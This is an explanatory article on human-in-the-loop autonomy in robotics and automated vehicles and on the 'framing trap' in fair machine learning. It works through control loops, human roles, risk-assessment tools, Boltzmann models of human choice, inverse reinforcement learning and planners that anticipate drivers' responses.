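# Human-in-the-loop autonomy and the framing trap

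## What is human-in-the-loop autonomy?

Human-in-the-loop (HIL) autonomy is research that builds human behaviour into the control of robots, vehicles and other automated physical systems. Examples include a car merging between human drivers and a power grid whose load depends on when people cook dinner. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) named the field in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, a paper on how universities should train graduate students in artificial intelligence. They group it with AI safety and fair machine learning and interpret all three as attempts to avoid the framing trap, the error of modelling too little of the system whose safety or fairness is at stake.

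The loop in the name is a feedback loop, the basic object of control engineering.

### The feedback loop

Cruise control in a car is a simple case, which Bernhardsson (2020) uses to teach the subject in *Introduction to Control*. The driver sets a desired speed. The system measures the actual speed, compares the two, and opens or closes the throttle according to the difference. The new throttle setting changes the speed, which the system measures again, closing the loop. A system that fixed the throttle once and never measured the speed would be "open loop", and the car would slow down on every hill.

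Five terms describe this loop, and they carry over to robots among people. The *state* is what a designer needs to know about the system at one moment in order to work out what happens next; here it is the car's speed. The *action* is what the machine does to change the state, here the throttle setting. A *disturbance* is an input that the machine does not choose, such as the slope of the road. The *dynamics* are the equations that say how the state changes over time, given the action and the disturbance. The *controller*, which machine-learning researchers usually call a policy, is the rule that turns what the machine senses into what it does next. Write x for the state, u for the action, d for the disturbance and x′ for the state a moment later. Then

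x′ = f(x, u, d), with u = π(x),

where f stands for the dynamics and π for the controller.

Suppose, for example, that a hill takes 2 km/h off the car's speed every second, and once a second the controller adds enough throttle to recover half the shortfall it measures. The speed falls until the shortfall reaches 4 km/h, when the 2 km/h correction exactly cancels the effect of the hill and the car holds steady at 4 km/h below its target. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion to a control textbook, explains that engineers remove this remaining error with a second term that grows for as long as the error lasts. Strengthening the correction instead is riskier, because a controller that added 2.5 km/h for each km/h of shortfall would overshoot by more each time. Since feedback can stabilize or destabilize a system, control engineers put much of their effort into proving which will happen.

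If a person is driving another car in front, the state must also include the gap between the cars and the speed of the one ahead. The driver's braking is a disturbance, because the controller does not choose it. Control engineers call such a system underactuated, meaning that the controller can command only some of its motion. A designer can set a limit on the disturbance, since no car brakes harder than its tyres allow, and prepare for the worst case within that limit. Alternatively, the designer can write a human model, a mathematical description of what the driver is likely, or able, to do next. If the driver also watches the automated car and reacts to it, each party's behaviour becomes an input to the other's, and the person is fully part of the feedback loop.

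### From remote control to human-robot interaction

People controlled the earliest robots. Nikola Tesla demonstrated a radio-controlled boat in 1898 and described it as having "a borrowed mind". The mind was his own, since he steered the boat from a distance. *Early History of Robotics and Human-Machine-Interaction*, a chapter in the online edition of a survey by Goodrich and Schultz (2008), traces this history from Tesla's boat through wartime attempts to fly bombers by remote control to the underwater vehicles that search for lost ships.

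Human factors research developed as a separate discipline to study the mistakes people make when they steer machines. It combined engineering psychology, ergonomics and accident analysis, and much of its material came from aviation. *Relation to Other Fields*, another chapter of the survey, describes a modern airliner as a very capable robot that carries its operator.

Direct steering also works poorly when the signal takes a long time to travel, because the operator corrects an error that has already changed. The engineers Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control for such cases, in which a machine acts and a person monitors it and steps in. According to *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), the operator would issue high-level commands, such as a goal, and a lower-level automatic routine would carry them out. Sheridan later defined the operator's role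 as "intermittently programming" a computer that closes the control loop by itself, as quoted in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-step scale that runs from direct control by a person to supervision of a machine.

Human-robot interaction became a field of its own in the 1990s. An annual symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers began in 1992, though roboticists dominated it at first. *Emergence of HRI as a Field* gives more weight to later events, above all a 2001 workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The workshop's organisers set out to mix disciplines. A dedicated conference followed in 2006. The important change for HIL autonomy was mathematical. Researchers had studied how a human overseer copes with a robot, and they now also formulated the problem from the robot's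 side, with the person as something to predict and plan around.

Meanwhile, computers had taken over the control of systems other than robots, such as networks of traffic signals and power grids. Engineers call a system cyber-physical when software senses and steers a physical process. Human behaviour matters in these systems too. Because electricity is hard to store, a grid has to match its generation to what millions of people switch on from moment to moment.

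### A name from outside

Andrus and colleagues introduce HIL autonomy as "a term we use" for emerging work on human-robot interaction and cyber-physical systems. They concede that identifying this field is "perhaps more speculative" than identifying the other two fields. They describe work on improving physical interaction by sensing people and predicting their behaviour, and work on designing systems that stay resilient in complicated or unstable environments.

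Their example of a lane change shows how the two work together. An automated car might plan an assertive lane change based on how it predicts the drivers around it will behave. A safety check takes effect if those drivers behave in ways the prediction did not cover. Above both, a traffic-level planner might order the lane change only where it helps the overall flow of traffic.

The label "HIL autonomy" has not spread far. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) use it again in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, but all four also co-wrote the first paper. Researchers who do this kind of work seem to prefer other names. Duke University has a Humans and Autonomy Lab, the University of Illinois has a Human-Centered Autonomy Lab, and Hagenow and colleagues write of shared control and shared autonomy. The phrase "human in the loop" is fairly common. For example, *Cognitive Autonomy for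 Human CPS*, a project that the National Science Foundation funded from 2019 to 2025, aimed to model, predict and control cyber-physical systems "with a human in the loop". Researchers do this work and would recognise the description, but "HIL autonomy" is a name given by observers, and Andrus and colleagues defined what it covers.

### Where the person stands

A person can occupy at least four places in such a system, and each puts them in a different part of the equations.

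In human-in-the-loop autonomy, a human operator provides some or all of the control. For example, police and soldiers use remotely controlled robots, often with an arm mounted on top, to approach suspicious packages. *Problem Domains in HRI* describes operating these robots as demanding because the operator must piece the scene together from several cameras while driving the robot and working the arm.

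A bystander gives the machine no commands and may not know it is there. Dean and colleagues use the example of a consumer drone. Designers draw the model's boundary around the drone and its surroundings, including people, and then compute numerical guarantees that the drone will not hit anyone. They treat the bystander's movements as a disturbance, which they may or may not try to predict.

A person who acts as a teacher changes the controller by correcting it. CPS-VO's research project abstract *Efficient Human-in-the-loop Learning for Human-centric Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes this kind of learning for driver assistance and for exoskeletons, powered frames that help the wearer move. For example, a wearer who corrects the timing of one step changes the rule that controls the next step.

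The fourth place belongs to members of an affected population, who live with the combined effect of many automated decisions. When routing software directs a large fleet of automated cars, it changes how much traffic the roads can carry. It can also induce demand, meaning that people make extra trips because travel has become easier. Someone who lives on a street that the software uses as a short cut does not steer or teach the system. In the equations, this person is a small part of a traffic flow or is missing.

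Older lists of roles are more detailed in some respects. Scholtz's taxonomy includes supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander, and Goodrich and Schultz adopt it and add mentor and information consumer. Everyone in these roles deals with a particular robot in some way, so the list doesn't include the resident of the short cut.

### Other meanings of "human in the loop"

Outside robotics, the phrase usually means something else. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) note that computer scientists use it both for an annotator who labels the training examples on which a learning system's predictions are least certain, and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux consider only runtime, when the system is operating, and classify human involvement by its causal role. A person is *in* the loop, acting as a gate, if the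 system would not produce its output without them. If the system produces its output by default but the person can stop or change it, the person is *on* the loop, acting as a switch.

Someone who must approve each decision is therefore a gate, and someone who has thirty seconds to veto it is a switch, although the usual scales of automation put these two arrangements on adjacent levels. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction and recommends the gate for infrequent decisions, such as planning a trajectory. The annotator's labels shape what the system learns, but they are finished before the system makes the decisions in question, so the annotator is neither a gate nor a switch.

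One vehicle can combine several arrangements. Baum and Laux imagine an automated car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes (a gate) and chooses its own route unless someone objects (a switch). It also brakes in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust the braking's trigger distance beforehand. Baum and Laux class this as an anticipatory form of being on the loop.

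Robotaxis show how much the classification can matter. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) puts about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company insists that these agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026); only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, replies that "driver or assistant" is the wrong question. In Koopman's view, an agent who tells a car whether a traffic light is red is responsible for that decision, because the car could not make it alone.

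Under Baum and Laux's test, the answer depends on whether the car can proceed without the advice or reject it. Seven US operators told Senator Ed Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) reports that a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

In HIL autonomy, a human can be in the loop without approving or supervising anything. A pedestrian in front of an automated car is in the loop because the controller's equations contain a term for where people may walk, and because the walking and the driving affect each other. *Society-in-the-Loop* warns that talk of a human in the loop suggests an expert's presence has settled the problem of regulation. In the pedestrian's case, there may be no expert, only a forecast of someone who has no say in what the car does.

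### What the field tries to achieve

Andrus and colleagues say the field is organised around the risk of accidents, by which they mean states in which something goes physically wrong. This definition suits control theory well because accidents become a set of states, and the controller's task is to keep the system's state x out of that set for every disturbance within the agreed limits. The practice of proving this in advance, and of adding backup hardware in case the proof rests on a bad assumption, comes largely from aerospace.

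Human-in-the-loop (HIL) autonomy aims for useful performance as well as safety, since a machine could avoid accidents by doing nothing. *Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS* sought a system "highly responsive to the human" that still keeps its safety, reliability and performance. The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds comfort to safety and efficiency as a goal of work on human-robot interaction. Dean and colleagues write that HIL autonomy values precise control in the presence of human activity, and they find little debate in it about what people ought to want. Its open questions are more practical, such as whether an automated car should behave submissively at a four-way stop, and lose a few seconds, if human drivers then find it easier to coordinate with.

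The two halves of the aim conflict, because every human movement that a controller must allow for rules out some actions it could otherwise take. If a car's controller had to allow for any pedestrian leaping into the road at any moment, the car could hardly drive past a busy pavement, whereas it could pass at full speed if the controller ignored that possibility.

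## What is the framing trap?

The framing trap is a mistake about what to include in a model. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a "failure to model the entire system" over which a social criterion, such as fairness, is to hold. The paper is about fair machine learning, whose researchers try to stop learned predictions from disadvantaging particular groups, and its main example is a criminal court. Andrus and colleagues later extended the idea to robots and added safety as a criterion.

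Leaving things out is normal practice in computer science. Students learn in their first course to treat a component as a black box, which they can use if they know its inputs, its outputs and how the outputs depend on the inputs. Selbst and colleagues object to this habit when the property of interest belongs to a larger system than the component. In their view, fairness is a property of a court system or a labour market, and they call it a category error to think that a piece of software inside one can be fair on its own.

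### Three nested frames

Some American courts use software to help decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. These risk assessment tools commonly predict whether the defendant will miss a court date. Selbst and colleagues describe three frames that a designer could draw around such a tool, each enclosing the one before.

In the algorithmic frame, the designer has a table of data on past defendants, a label for each (appeared or did not appear), and a program that learns to predict the label from the data. The designer can ask how accurate the predictions are, and whether they stay accurate for defendants the program has not seen. Fairness has no definition in this frame, because the designer takes the table and the labels as given.

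The data frame also includes those inputs and outputs, so the designer can ask where the labels came from, add each defendant's race or sex, and compare the results for different groups. Much of the research on fair machine learning uses this frame. Some researchers correct the training data, while others add a fairness requirement to the quantity that the program optimises.

The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the prediction. (A sociotechnical system consists of machines and the people, organisations and rules that make them work.) The tool produces a score, which the court considers when deciding whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. This is the only frame in which anyone can ask whether those decisions are fair.

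### The court example

Selbst and colleagues give no figures for their example, so these are invented. Suppose a tool flags 300 of 1,000 defendants as high risk in each of two groups, A and B. An auditor working in the data frame finds no disparity. Judges then release everyone the tool did not flag, along with 10% of the flagged defendants in group A and 30% of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
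|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as high risk | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged but released | 30 | 90 |
| Detained | 270 | 210 |

The tool flags 30% of each group, but judges release 10% of the people flagged in group A and 30% of those flagged in group B. As a result, the court detains 27% of group A and 21% of group B. If the tool flags a share f of a group and judges release a share r of those flagged, the detention rate is f(1 − r). The vendor's guarantee covers only f. Since f is 0.3 for both groups, the detention gap is 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.06, or six percentage points, and is due entirely to the difference in r.

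If judges released the same share of flagged defendants in both groups, the gap here would stay at zero. Equal release rates would not guarantee this in general, because a fairness guarantee may hold only at particular score thresholds. Judges who detain only the defendants with the highest scores effectively raise the threshold, and the groups may be unequal at the new one. Selbst and colleagues add that some judges may ignore the scores and others may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

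*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a similar case from Megan Stevenson's research in Kentucky, where risk assessment benefited white defendants more than black ones. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. The release rates of 10% and 30% in the invented court could arise in the same way, without any judge treating two defendants differently. A designer who modelled "the judge" as one average person would find the gap and misread its cause.

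The same problem can arise between two pieces of software. *Science and Technology Studies*, a page on abstraction traps, puts it as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair." Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employer uses two screening programs and interviews only applicants who pass both. Tested alone, each program passes 50 of 100 applicants from each group. If both programs pass the same 50 people in one group, but only 25 people in the other group pass both, the second group gets half as many interviews even though each program passed the two groups at the same rate.

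### The other four traps

Selbst and colleagues describe four more traps, which partly explain the framing trap and partly limit what a wider frame can achieve.

The portability trap is reusing a system designed for one social setting in another, where it may mislead or harm people. Programmers value code that runs anywhere, and the easiest way to write it is to leave out the social setting, so the wish for portability is one reason people fall into the framing trap. Andrus and colleagues also describe how the framing trap can lead to the portability trap, when someone draws a frame that suits one setting and assumes it suits the next, for instance by treating pretrial detention like a loan application. Avoiding the framing trap therefore makes a tool harder to reuse. A tool that accounts for how rural Kentucky judges respond to scores is of little use in a city until someone measures how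 judges respond there.

The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not, and a model that records only outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. Definitions of fairness can also conflict. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a prominent risk tool, flagged Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not. The tool's maker replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both statements can be true, and mathematics cannot settle which one matters more. A wider frame cannot settle it either, because somebody would still have to choose the measure even with a complete model of the court.

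Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Because of these changes, any model of those people can go out of date. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous or resist it because a private company produced it, and their response may change once they have seen a few hundred scores. Defendants may adapt too. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire, and one question asked how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses why it is being asked has a reason to lie.

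In the invented court, a designer who knew the release rates could equalise detentions by flagging 233 people in group A instead of 300. Judges would release about 23 of them and detain 210. But if the judges came to trust the shorter list more, and released only 5% of the people on it, they would detain 221.

The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may involve no technology. A designer who starts with a tool and keeps widening the frame will never reach a frame that excludes the tool. A state that wanted fewer people in jail before trial could adopt a presumption of release for anyone charged with a nonviolent crime, and it would not need risk scores for them. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest working through the traps in reverse order, so that a team asks whether to build anything before asking what to put in the model.

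### Heterogeneous engineering

The proposed remedy, "heterogeneous engineering", comes from a 1987 study of Portuguese expansion by the sociologist John Law. Engineers practise it when they consider together what each technical part will do and what the people who operate it or live alongside it will do. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone, which needs a battery and a wireless protocol to make a call, but also a network company, a regulator and a standards body. They compare separating machine learning from its social context to designing a phone without any knowledge of data plans or regulators.

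They want designers to widen the system's boundary to include things like incentives, institutions and habits of decision-making, but they do not propose to engineer people's decisions. They also concede that including every person and thing connected with a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction. Their practical rule is to include at least one technical element and at least one social element, such as an institution, a regulation or a possible human action. The designer should also tell others where the boundary is, so that they know what any guarantee covers.

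A designer could follow this rule in the court example by adding the judges' release rates. The designer might then guarantee that the detention gap will stay below one percentage point if judges in this county keep releasing flagged defendants at last year's rates. This promise is narrower than "the tool is fair" but more useful, because the court can check it.

However, the rule does not fit the definition very well. Under the definition, anyone who models less than the entire system has fallen into the trap, but including a single social element is enough to satisfy the rule. A model that includes the judges still omits the police, whose arrests determine who comes before the court and what the training data contain. Taken literally, the definition makes the trap unavoidable, so it makes more sense to ask whether the designer has left out anything that would change the answer.

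Newer methods try to search for such omissions systematically. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for "fairness hazards" in the interactions among people, software and AI while a team is still deciding what a system must do.

### The three frames around a robot

Andrus and colleagues call the frame a "bounding box". They cite aerospace as an industry that has learned to draw a large one, since people who develop flight technology must also understand flight-deck procedures and air traffic control.

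The three frames have rough counterparts for a robot. For example, an automated car might approach a crossing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h; the numbers are again invented). The narrowest frame contains only the controller, and a designer can ask whether it commands full braking whenever its input shows a person within 20 metres.

With the sensors and the physics inside the frame, the designer can ask whether the car will stop in time. Brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second need 10 metres to stop it. On a wet road, where they slow it by only 4, they need 12.5 metres. If the sensors take half a second to detect the person, the car travels another 5 metres before it brakes, for a wet-road total of 17.5 metres. The car still stops in time, with 2.5 metres to spare.

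Once the frame includes people and institutions, the 20 metres becomes an assumption about behaviour. Suppose pedestrians learn that the car always stops for them and begin to step out when it is only 15 metres away. The car can no longer stop in time on a wet road, even though its controller, sensors and brakes have not changed. The designer would also have to ask how closely human drivers follow the car, and whether the company's remote staff are under pressure to keep it moving.

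The parallel with the court is imperfect, because an auditor in the data frame cannot observe detention, which a judge decides later. A collision is a physical event, so a robot's designer can define it and prove things about it once the frame includes the sensors and physics. This makes it easier to get started in robotics than in fair machine learning, but designers may also be more tempted to stop at that frame. Human-in-the-loop autonomy goes further by adding a model of the pedestrian, which is why Andrus and colleagues can describe it as an attempt to avoid the trap.

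### Criticism and revision

Several later writers accept that the traps exist but find the advice on avoiding them incomplete. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers have never made clear what "social context" is, which makes it hard for designers to include it in their models. They define it as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts react to each other and change as they do. It contains agents, the artifacts they produce, and "precepts" (the needs, beliefs and assumptions that drive agents' behaviour).

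One kind of precept is a person's theory of what causes a problem. Because everyone's theory is incomplete, Martin and colleagues want developers to build a shared one with the people a product will affect. Their proposed method is system dynamics, which maps feedback loops and delays. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) proposes the same method to help both people and AI systems reason about society. A control engineer would recognise the loops but would have trouble measuring the quantities in them. Unlike a car's speed, which is easy to measure, precepts are mostly invisible and "extremely difficult to measure", according to Martin and colleagues.

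Fish and Stark (2020), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, call earlier work of this kind "salutary" but think it neither settles whether formal models of human values are useful nor gives designers detailed guidance. They propose, among other goals, that a model's values should be legible and open to contest.

Other criticism bears on the remedy itself. Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, argue that fairness metrics and new documentation add to the formal method without getting beyond it. A term for the judges' release rate looks like another such addition. *Abstracted Away* (2026) uses "position abstraction" to mean reducing the people a system affects to variables without context, which makes harm to them easier to ignore. Narayanan notes that judges often override a risk score for moral reasons that the tool's designers left out,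 such as the lower culpability of young defendants. The court formula, f(1 − r), loses these reasons because it represents a judge's mercy towards a nineteen-year-old only as a tiny increase in r.

Green and Viljoen would keep formal models, which can make a complicated problem tractable. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) identifies several uses for them that do not depend on technology solving the problem. One is "rebuttal", which means showing the limits of what technical means can achieve. The court calculation is crude, but it does this by showing that a vendor cannot guarantee equal detention by flagging the groups equally.

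Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model's predictions can be unjust in themselves, not only the decisions people make with them. Their example is exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the norm in camera design. Under their principle, a model is just only if its performance for disadvantaged groups could not improve without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones.

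They also think it is circular to judge predictions by the decisions that follow. A court cites the prediction to justify the detention, so the prediction's justification should not depend on the detention. They also worry that engineers will adjust predictions to bring about the society they prefer and bypass the democratic process. An example is the designer who flags 233 people in group A instead of 300 to cancel out what the judges do.

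One reply to the worry about democracy is that a designer can model the judges without compensating for them. The designer can publish the six-point gap and leave the response to the legislature. Narayanan, who wants much wider models, also thinks democratic politics should decide how much disparity is acceptable. The narrow frame has serious problems too. Bias audits of hiring software are standard, but a program that scored applicants at random could pass one. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its software's predictions are valid.

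Lazar and Stone accept that just outcomes and procedures matter more than just predictions, but their objection still weakens the claim that model-level fairness is a category error. If a car's pedestrian detector missed wheelchair users twice as often as people on foot, it would be unfair even if the car had not yet hit anyone, and its makers could find the fault without modelling the city.

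## How does a controller predict what people will do?

The simplest way for a controller to model a person is as a moving obstacle. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes three common versions. The planner, the part of the controller that chooses the car's actions for the next few seconds, assumes that another driver will keep the same speed, will follow one of several known paths, or may do anything within fixed limits. It then keeps the car out of the other driver's way.

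In all three versions, the prediction stays the same whatever the automated car does. A car waiting to join a busy motorway therefore predicts that nobody will make a gap for it. According to *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), cars that plan this way may never merge and can get stuck at four-way stops. Human drivers handle both situations by edging forward and watching whether anyone yields.

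A complete model would treat the interaction as a mathematical game, because each driver's best action depends on what the other does. Dragan gives three reasons for not solving this game. First, the computation takes too long. Second, the game usually has several equilibria (pairs of plans that neither party would want to change alone), so the car could not tell which one the driver was following. Third, people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. Researchers therefore keep the assumption that people pursue their own interests and simplify the rest.

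### The noisily rational model

People mostly do what suits them, but not every time. The noisily rational model turns this observation into probabilities. Its other name is the Boltzmann model, because it has the same form as Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the energies of particles in a gas. If V(a) is the value of action a to the person, then

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to them. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

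Suppose an automated car signals to move into a driver's lane. The driver can slow down, hold speed, or speed up to close the gap, and these options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the driver (invented values).

| Action | Value | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off | 2 | 67% | 95% |
| Hold speed | 1 | 24% | 4.7% |
| Speed up | 0 | 9% | 0.2% |

At β = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the driver eases off with probability 7.39/11.11. At β = 3 they are 403, 20 and 1. If β were zero, each action would have a probability of one third. Easing off is the most likely action at both β = 1 and β = 3, but the chance that the driver closes the gap is about 1 in 11 at β = 1 and 1 in 420 at β = 3, so a planner should probably treat the two drivers differently.

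Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so nobody can use behaviour to measure β and the scale of the values separately. Dragan and Sadigh leave β out of the formula, which makes it part of the scale of the values. They also apply the formula to whole sequences of steering and braking instead of single actions.

### Learning what a person values

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates these values from recorded behaviour. It searches for a reward, a score for each situation and action, that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that earns a high total.

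The search needs a list of things the person might care about, which researchers call features. Sadigh used five for driving: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable under the Boltzmann model.

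Suppose a driver weighs two features, gap and speed. When another car cuts in, braking adds 10 metres to the gap but reduces the driver's speed by 5 km/h. If each metre has weight g and each km/h has weight s, braking is worth 10g − 5s more than holding speed. If the driver brakes 80% of the time, then at β = 1 this difference must be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Many pairs of weights fit. But suppose that in other recordings braking adds only 5 metres for the same loss of speed, and the driver brakes half the time. Then 5g − 5s = 0, and the only solution to both equations is g = s = 0.28. These weights predict that the driver would brake about 70% of the time if braking added 8 metres for the same loss of speed, a case that nobody recorded.

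The second set of recordings was needed because recordings from only one kind of situation could not distinguish a preference for space from a dislike of slowing down. Sadigh's own recordings came from a single driver in a simulator, among automated cars that followed fixed routes.

Some tasks are too awkward for people to demonstrate well, such as moving a robot arm with seven joints. For these, Sadigh asked people which of two trajectories they preferred, and used a Boltzmann formula for the answers. The algorithm chose each pair so that either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining candidate rewards. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, the robot treats the person's reward as its own unknown objective.)

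### Planning around a driver's response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) includes a learned model of a human driver in the car's planning problem. The system is underactuated because the car can influence the driver but not directly control them.

Write R_H for the driver's total reward over the next few moments, R_R for the car's, x for the present state, and u_H and u_R for the two sequences of actions. For any plan u_R that the car might adopt, the planner predicts the driver's best response,

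u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H),

and then picks the plan that turns out best for the car once the driver has responded:

u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(u_R)).

The car carries out only the first step of this plan, observes what the driver does, and plans again.

To see how this differs from an obstacle model, suppose a car can wait or merge ahead of a driver. If it waits, the car and driver both score 0. If it merges and the driver brakes, the car scores 2 and the driver −3. If it merges and the driver holds speed, they collide, and the car scores −100 and the driver −20. An obstacle planner predicts that the driver will hold speed whatever the car does, so it waits. The response planner predicts that the driver will brake if the car merges, because −3 is better than −20, so it merges.

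Real steering and braking vary continuously, and the planner cannot list every option. It improves a plan by small adjustments, for which it needs to know how much the driver's best response shifts when the car's plan shifts slightly. There is no formula for the best response itself. However, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero at the driver's optimum and has to stay zero as u_R changes. Differentiating that condition gives

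du_H\*/du_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R,

which a computer can evaluate fast enough to plan in close to real time.

This method makes two strong assumptions: that the driver correctly anticipates the car's plan, which is plausible only over a short period, and that the driver takes that plan as fixed and does not try to influence the car in return. Game theorists call this a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which the car is always the leader.

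### What the car did, and how drivers responded

A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the car merging behind a driver when it uses the obstacle model and ahead when it uses the response model. At a four-way stop, the car backed up slightly, and the human driver went first. The researchers had given the car a reward for getting the driver through the crossing first, but nobody had programmed reversing as a signal; the optimisation produced it.

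The user study had ten participants, all with at least two years' driving experience, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. It compared a car rewarded only for safe, fast driving with one also rewarded for affecting the participant. The second car was rewarded for slowing the participant down in one scenario, making them move left or right in another, and getting them to cross first in the third. It succeeded in all three, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Participants slowed when the car pulled in front of them, though their behaviour did not match the model's predictions exactly.

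The study therefore gives good evidence that such a car can push drivers in a direction its designers choose, at least where a crash has no consequences. The comparison with the obstacle model bears more directly on whether traffic runs better as a result. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the response planner was more efficient.

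The car began edging forward in a later version, which Sadigh built because drivers differ. This version tracks the probability that the other driver is attentive, and earns a reward for becoming more certain. Suppose the probability starts at 50%. If the car stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers behave much the same, so it learns almost nothing. If it nudges towards the other driver's lane, and 80% of attentive drivers brake but only 20% of distracted ones do, then seeing the driver brake raises the probability to 80%. The reward for certainty led the car to nudge into lanes, brake lightly in front of people and inch into crossings.

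Sadigh tested this on eight drivers, who played a game on a phone during the distracted runs. On average, the car assigned "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when drivers were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted, and probing gave more accurate estimates than passive observation. But the reward that balanced safety against progress was inadequate. The car sometimes came dangerously close to the human driver, and there were collisions.

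### Motion that people can read

People also have to predict the machine. Motion is legible if an observer can work out its goal early, and a planner can aim for this by using the Boltzmann model to represent how a person infers the machine's goal from its motion.

A robot can make its goal clearer by taking a slightly longer route. Suppose its hand is reaching for the left of two cups, each 50 cm away and about 18 cm apart. After 20 cm of a straight reach, the hand is 30 cm from the left cup and 32 cm from the right one. This route is direct for the left cup and would be only 2 cm too long for the right. If the observer expects efficient motion, with β = 0.4 for each extra centimetre, the odds on the left cup are exp(0.4 × 2) to 1, a probability of 69%. If the hand swings out to the left, it might be 32 cm from the left cup and 37 cm from the right after the same distance. The route is then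 2 cm too long for the left cup but 7 cm too long for the right, and the probability rises to 88%.

In the crossing scenario, significantly more participants went first when the car was trying to get them to, although its reward contained no term for communication. Dragan describes the car's reversing as effectively a signal, but it also makes the crossing physically safer for the other driver. The experiment therefore cannot show whether participants understood the car's intention or simply saw more room.

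Dragan's group has usually written legibility directly into a robot's objective. In principle, legibility should follow from planning the interaction well, since a robot does better when people understand it. But the planner then has to model what people believe about the robot, which takes even more computation.

### Where the models go wrong

A person's goals may differ from the ones in the model. Sadigh represented a distracted driver by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. Suppose this changes the driver's score for holding speed in the merging example from −20 to −4. Braking, at −3, is still the best response, so the car still merges. But under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the driver holds speed 27% of the time, and the car's average score for merging is 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 100, or about −25. The 2016 planner doesn't account for this risk because it uses only the driver's best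 response. Sadigh says planning with probabilities is a necessary next step.

Lowering that weight also misdescribes the driver. Someone looking at a phone wants to avoid a collision as much as anyone else, but has a false belief about where the other car is.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) addresses mistakes people make because they misjudge how their actions affect the world. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people know these effects, so it can treat the result of an error as something the person wanted. The researchers recorded 12 people attempting tasks with known goals in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with small thrusters, and estimated the laws of motion under which each player's actions would have made sense. The players behaved as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The software then worked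 out where each player expected a key press to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. Players crashed significantly less often with this help, and their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The method depended on knowing the goals in advance. When a program estimates goals and beliefs together, different combinations can explain the same behaviour. A driver who doesn't brake for a merging car may not have seen it, or may have decided not to give way. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, a program that estimated both at once did better than guessing but much worse than their method.

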